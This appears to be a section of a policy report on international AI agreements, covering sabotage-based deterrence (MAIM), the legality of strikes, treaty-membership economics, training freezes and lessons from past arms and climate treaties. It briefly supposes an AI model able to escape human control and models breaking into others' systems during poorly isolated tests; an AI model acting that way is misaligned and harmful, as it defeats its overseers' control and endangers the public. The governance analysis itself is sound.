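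Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance, so governments should make the temptation to sabotage as predictable as possible. The argument is serious because states have already sabotaged nuclear programmes without an agreed doctrine. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges.

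MAIM does not need the target's consent, so it could apply to a developer that has left a treaty or never joined one. Inspection could still make MAIM safer, because a government that let its rival confirm that a site was only running finished models would give the rival less reason to attack the site.

### Objections to the use of force

Both proposals have a weak legal basis. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves. Article 51, which the MIRI draft cites, refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act shortly before a clearly imminent attack, but training a model is not an armed attack, and the model's owner may not intend one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United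 States, unanimously condemned the strike. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to punish one another for such strikes, but their promise would not bind a non-member, and the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty.

A government might also attack the wrong site or attack too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that deterrence needs a stage of AI progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt in time. Satellites cannot detect training itself, and progress through better algorithms would be even harder to detect. Governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies, which can be wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

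Past strikes have had mixed results. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger secret programme, whereas Syria apparently never replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. In October 2026 Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But the attacks on Iran ended most inspections, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium that worried it most. An AI developer could copy a model's parameters to another site before a strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising but likely to slow progress rather than stop it permanently.

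That paper also warns of escalation. Covert sabotage may delay a project without starting a war, but developers will improve their defences against it. If those defences work, a rival's only remaining option would be missile strikes, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. A Chinese strike on an American data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another, and the attacker could not be sure that the target would treat it as a limited measure against AI. Placing data centres away from cities would reduce deaths but not remove this uncertainty.

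For the same reason, the threat is least believable against the strongest state. An Israeli threat against an Iranian plant was credible because Israel had bombed reactors before and Iran had no nuclear weapons. A group of European and Asian states could not credibly threaten to bomb a data centre in Texas, especially while many of them rely on American troops for their defence. They might be more willing to use covert sabotage, but an attacker that hides its identity cannot easily tell the target what it must do to end the attacks. The United States could threaten most of these states far more easily, so a general right to attack dangerous AI projects would mainly help it restrain its competitors.

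## Deciding whether to start without the leader, and on what terms

Governments that want inspections of training runs can wait for the leading developer's home state or begin without it. If they wait, all the important states accept the same duties together. But the leader's government then decides whether inspections happen, and in the meantime companies install more chips that inspectors will later have to find. Governments that begin early get trained inspectors and tested rules sooner, but they restrain only themselves.

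### The economics of joining

Economists have studied this choice for pollution treaties, where each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. No outside authority can make a state join, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. An agreement can attract many members only when cooperation has little to offer. When the possible gains are large, members have to do so much that leaving becomes tempting, and the agreement stays small.

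A simple version shows why. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth $1 billion to every one of the ten. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2 billion dollars. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than the $1 billion it gets back. Members of an agreement also count each other's benefits, so in a group of *k* members each cuts *k* units. If one leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit, and the remaining members cut *k* − 1 units each.

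| Members | Units cut by all ten countries | Net gain to each member | Net gain to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | $10 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 3 | 16 | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| 4 | 22 | $14 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 10 | 100 | $50 billion | $81.5 billion |

The agreement stops growing at three members and achieves 16 of a possible 100 units. All ten countries would be far better off cooperating, but each would do better still if the other nine cooperated without it.

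*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes to change that calculation with a tariff that makes staying out expensive. Each member would keep the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide above an agreed minimum, by a tax or any other method. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined. At $25 a tonne, every region joined with a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough for full membership, because the cost of joining had risen steeply while the penalty for staying out had not.

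In one of his examples, the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and save it only $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a tariff it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion a year, while joining would gain it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Overall, joining would then leave it $44.1 billion a year better off.

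Later work suggests that a more ambitious climate club would need much higher tariffs. Bourany (2024) found that the best club would combine a carbon tax of $110 a tonne with a 50 per cent tariff, and would still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran.

### Where the theory fails for AI

In these models, every tonne of emissions that members cut does some good whatever outsiders do. AI may be different if the main danger comes from the first model that can escape human control or help design a biological weapon, because one outsider could train that model while everyone else obeyed the rules. Nordhaus acknowledges that his model leaves out thresholds beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. Even with such a threshold, some countries could make up for another's emissions by cutting more of their own. Members of an AI treaty could not make up for an outsider's dangerous model in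 this way, because they would already be training none themselves.

This also changes the incentive to stay out. A polluter does best when everyone else cuts emissions and it does not, but a government that believed any developer's next model might cause a catastrophe would gain nothing by being the only one to continue. It might gladly stop if it were sure the others had stopped too, and inspections could provide that assurance. A government that considers its own models safe and its lead valuable will see only what it would lose by stopping, so changing what the leader's government believes about the danger might do more than any tariff to bring it into the regime.

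Nordhaus's penalties would also be weaker in an AI regime. He assumed that countries would amend trade law to permit the tariff and that non-members would not retaliate, which is hard to believe after the disputes over airlines, shipping and taxes. In his analysis, importing countries gain from the tariff, but members of an AI regime that exclude the best AI models lose the use of them. A tariff that works when joining costs a few billion dollars may have no effect on a government that expects AI to determine its military position.

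Some AI risks do add up the way pollution does. Each badly isolated test gives a model another chance to break into somebody's systems, so ten careful developers make the world a little safer even if an eleventh is careless. These are the risks that a treaty without the leader can reduce, and the work of Barrett and Nordhaus applies better to them than to other AI risks.

### A twelve-month freeze

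Suppose the members' best developer is six months behind an outsider. Members forbid all large training runs for twelve months, and the outsider continues at the same pace. At the end of the year, the outsider is twelve months further on and the members are where they started:

gap after the freeze = 6 months + 12 months = 18 months

The gap stays at 18 months if both sides then advance at the same speed. The freeze does not delay the next frontier model, because the outsider was going to build it first anyway. It does mean that a second developer reaches the same abilities a year later. That delay has some value if the danger grows with the number of companies that have a given model, but the benefit is small compared with the loss of a year's progress.

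The outsider might not keep the same pace. If it slowed by 10 per cent because nobody was close behind, the gap would be 16.8 months, and a model planned for the end of the year would arrive about six weeks late. If it hired the members' idle researchers and went 10 per cent faster, the gap would be 19.2 months and the model would arrive early. Nobody knows which is more likely. Developers in the states that signed the Call in September 2026 are also probably further behind than the six months assumed here.

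A freeze achieves more if the leader joins and a follower refuses than if the leader refuses, but only until the follower catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A twelve-month American freeze would therefore delay the frontier by about six months, and a three-month freeze by three.

Suppose the members replace the freeze with a duty to declare large runs and test the resulting models. If each test takes a month, a developer that trains two models a year loses two months a year if it waits for the results before starting its next run, but almost no time if it starts that run during the tests.

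| Rule for members | Gap after a year | Next frontier model | What members know about each other's large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | On schedule | What the companies publish |
| Freeze | 18 months | On schedule | Whether anyone has started one |
| Declaration and testing | 6 to 8 months | On schedule | Their size, their dates and the test results |

Declaration and testing do not slow the outsider either, but they let members find faults in their own models before customers do, share reports of failed containment and learn which instruments work in a real data centre. Members also have a functioning system to offer the leader if an accident or a change of government makes it more interested in joining. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls an agreement to exchange such warnings "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", though a useful one, because states can continue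 development with less risk of being surprised. Members without the leader should therefore start with declaration and testing, and keep any freeze or cap in reserve.

### The test ban, Kyoto and landmines

The negotiators of three treaties in the late 1990s had to decide how much depended on reluctant powers.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Not in force; 179 ratifications, but 9 of the 44 missing |
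| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, with 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force since 2005, but no emission limits since the end of 2020 |
| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | Any 40 states | In force since 1999; 161 members in February after five left |

The test ban's drafters required ratification by all 44 states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. This gave India a veto, even though it had already said that it would not sign. The other states that have not ratified are the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Egypt, Pakistan and North Korea, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Delegates to the treaty's 2025 conference considered a draft declaration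 regretting that the nuclear powers yet to ratify had made no tangible progress in two years (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025).

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to prepare for verification without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, and its staff started work four months later. They have since built most of the monitoring network described earlier. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), that year's work included certifying a station in China and recertifying one in the United States, though neither country has ratified the treaty. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

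The main nuclear powers' restraint in testing is impressive given that the test-ban treaty has no legal force, but they had already learned most of what they needed from earlier tests. An AI developer needs new training runs to improve its models, so it would give up much more by holding back. Voluntary restraint is also easy to end, and the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

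Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of rich countries' 1990 emissions. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. Because the United States had produced 36 per cent of those emissions, the others could reach the threshold only if Russia joined. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold was meant to prevent the treaty from starting without enough large emitters, but it also gave Russia bargaining power.

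Other governments also demanded better terms. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how Canada and Japan, worried that industry would move to countries without limits, insisted on generous credit for their forests before they ratified. Canada still exceeded its limit by a wide margin and left the Kyoto Protocol in December 2012. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could negotiate a looser limit for that period or decline to take part. An AI treaty would have the same fault if a developer could make up for an oversized training run by promising a smaller one later.

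When Nordhaus started his model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no tariff, the coalition collapsed in every simulation. He writes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the Protocol died at the end of 2012. It legally remained in force, and a smaller group that included the EU accepted further limits until 2020, but Japan and Russia did not.

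The negotiators of the Ottawa convention deferred least to the great powers. They refused the United States an exception for its mines in Korea, and the United States, Russia, China and India all stayed outside. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and open trade in them has almost ceased, partly because several non-members also stopped exporting them. In 2014 President Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula. President Trump relaxed the policy in 2020, President Biden restored most of it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to supply mines to Ukraine. The convention probably made mines less acceptable in Washington, but it could not stop presidents from changing American policy.

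The mine-ban convention's recent losses are more worrying for an AI agreement. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, a non-member that has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine declared its obligations suspended, although the convention does not provide for this. So an outsider's conduct can undo members' restraint even after a quarter of a century, and the members closest to the outsider are likely to leave first. Finland, one of the five, helped to launch the Call the following September.

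### Clauses for an early start

The entry rule decides who can prevent a treaty from taking effect. If the drafters require the United States and China to ratify, members can be sure that the treaty will never bind them without those two, but they may wait thirty years for it to start. Requiring only a set number of ratifications avoids that veto, but might produce a treaty among countries with no large data centres. Drafters could instead require members to hold a certain share of the world's computing power. In the 2025 database of AI supercomputers described earlier, the United States had about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. If those figures are roughly right, a treaty that required a third of the total could not start without the United States, and one that required 15 per cent would need at least one of the two.

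Different duties could therefore take effect under different conditions. Declaration and testing might start once 20 states had joined, while a cap on training might start only when members had more than 90 per cent of the world's computing power, which would require both leading states to join. But the cap might never start, and governments might come to treat the lighter duties as sufficient.

A waiver clause gives each state more choice over when it is bound. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set very demanding conditions for full entry into force but let any state waive them for itself. Eleven states had done so by 1969, and the treaty took effect among them. Argentina, Brazil and Chile, a group that included the region's most important doubters, did not fully accept it until 1994. A waiver clause lets cautious governments sign without being bound,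 but some may never agree to be bound.

Duties can also tighten when the leader joins. Members might declare their runs from the first day but accept a cap only once the leader's home state accepted the same one. In the earlier example, this would keep the gap at six months instead of 18. The conditional cap is also meant to attract the leader, but the EU had little success with similar offers on climate. According to Barrett, it proposed a carbon tax in 1992 on condition that other rich countries adopted one, and dropped the tax when they refused. It went to Kyoto offering a 15 per cent cut if others matched it, and settled for 8 per cent. In 2007 it promised to raise its next target from 20 to 30 per cent on similar terms, and never did. A conditional offer works only if the other side wants what it promises. The United States would value a Chinese promise to limit training, but it has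 little reason to accept a cap in return for the same promise from states whose developers are already behind.

A release clause protects members by loosening a treaty's limits if an outsider rejects or exceeds them. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936 limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The three governments then asked Japan whether it was building ships above the treaty's maximum of 35,000 tons. It would not say, so in June 1938 they raised the maximum to 45,000 tons, though Japan was building ships of more than 60,000.

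The naval powers were wise to act on a refusal to answer, since they could not measure the ships. Members of an AI treaty will seldom be able to measure an outsider's training run either. They could therefore free themselves from their obligations if the outsider's government did not answer a formal question within, say, 30 days, or if independent tests showed that a released model had passed an agreed level of ability. A compute threshold would be a bad trigger, because leading outsiders may have passed it before the treaty begins.

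A release clause should suspend only the cap, so that members keep declaring and testing even while they race to catch up. Without such a clause, a worried member's main remedy is to leave. The test ban treaty, for example, would let a state withdraw at six months' notice (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026). The clause can fail if a member that is tired of the cap exaggerates the evidence for release, so the verification body's staff should assess that evidence before members vote.

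Observer status lets an outsider attend meetings and learn how the inspections work before committing. The United States first sent observers to a meeting of the Ottawa convention in 2009, five years before Obama restricted its use of landmines, though nobody can show that attending led to the restrictions. An observer could also get members' information and influence their rules without accepting any duties. Members could limit this risk by denying observers a vote and giving them only the kinds of information that the observers themselves provide, such as incident reports.

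Shared benefits give states a reason to join that does not depend on what the leader does. The ozone treaty's fund for poorer countries, for example, had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits would appeal much more to Kenya than to the United States, which already has both. A leading company might be more interested in one test that every member accepted instead of thirty national ones.

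Members can also disagree over how to divide the gains. In Nordhaus's example, three countries share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then make one of them a better offer. The ozone fund avoided part of this problem by using the UN's existing scale to decide how much each rich country paid. An AI treaty should likewise set its formula in advance.

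Finally, the two leading states could make a limited agreement that others join later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the partial test ban in Moscow in July 1963 in less than two weeks, and more than 100 states had signed it by the time it took effect in October. Starting with the strongest states avoids the gap in the earlier example, and those states are already bound by the rules when others join. The first agreement might require only that Washington and Beijing tell each other about very large training runs in advance. An accession clause would let other states join on the same terms and receive the same notices.

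Such an agreement may suit its founders better than everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, by testing underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–Chinese halt without wider enforcement would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Both governments must also want an agreement. Daley points out that a state has no reason to warn its rival if it expects its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage, so an exchange of warnings is most likely while both sides doubt that any lead will last.
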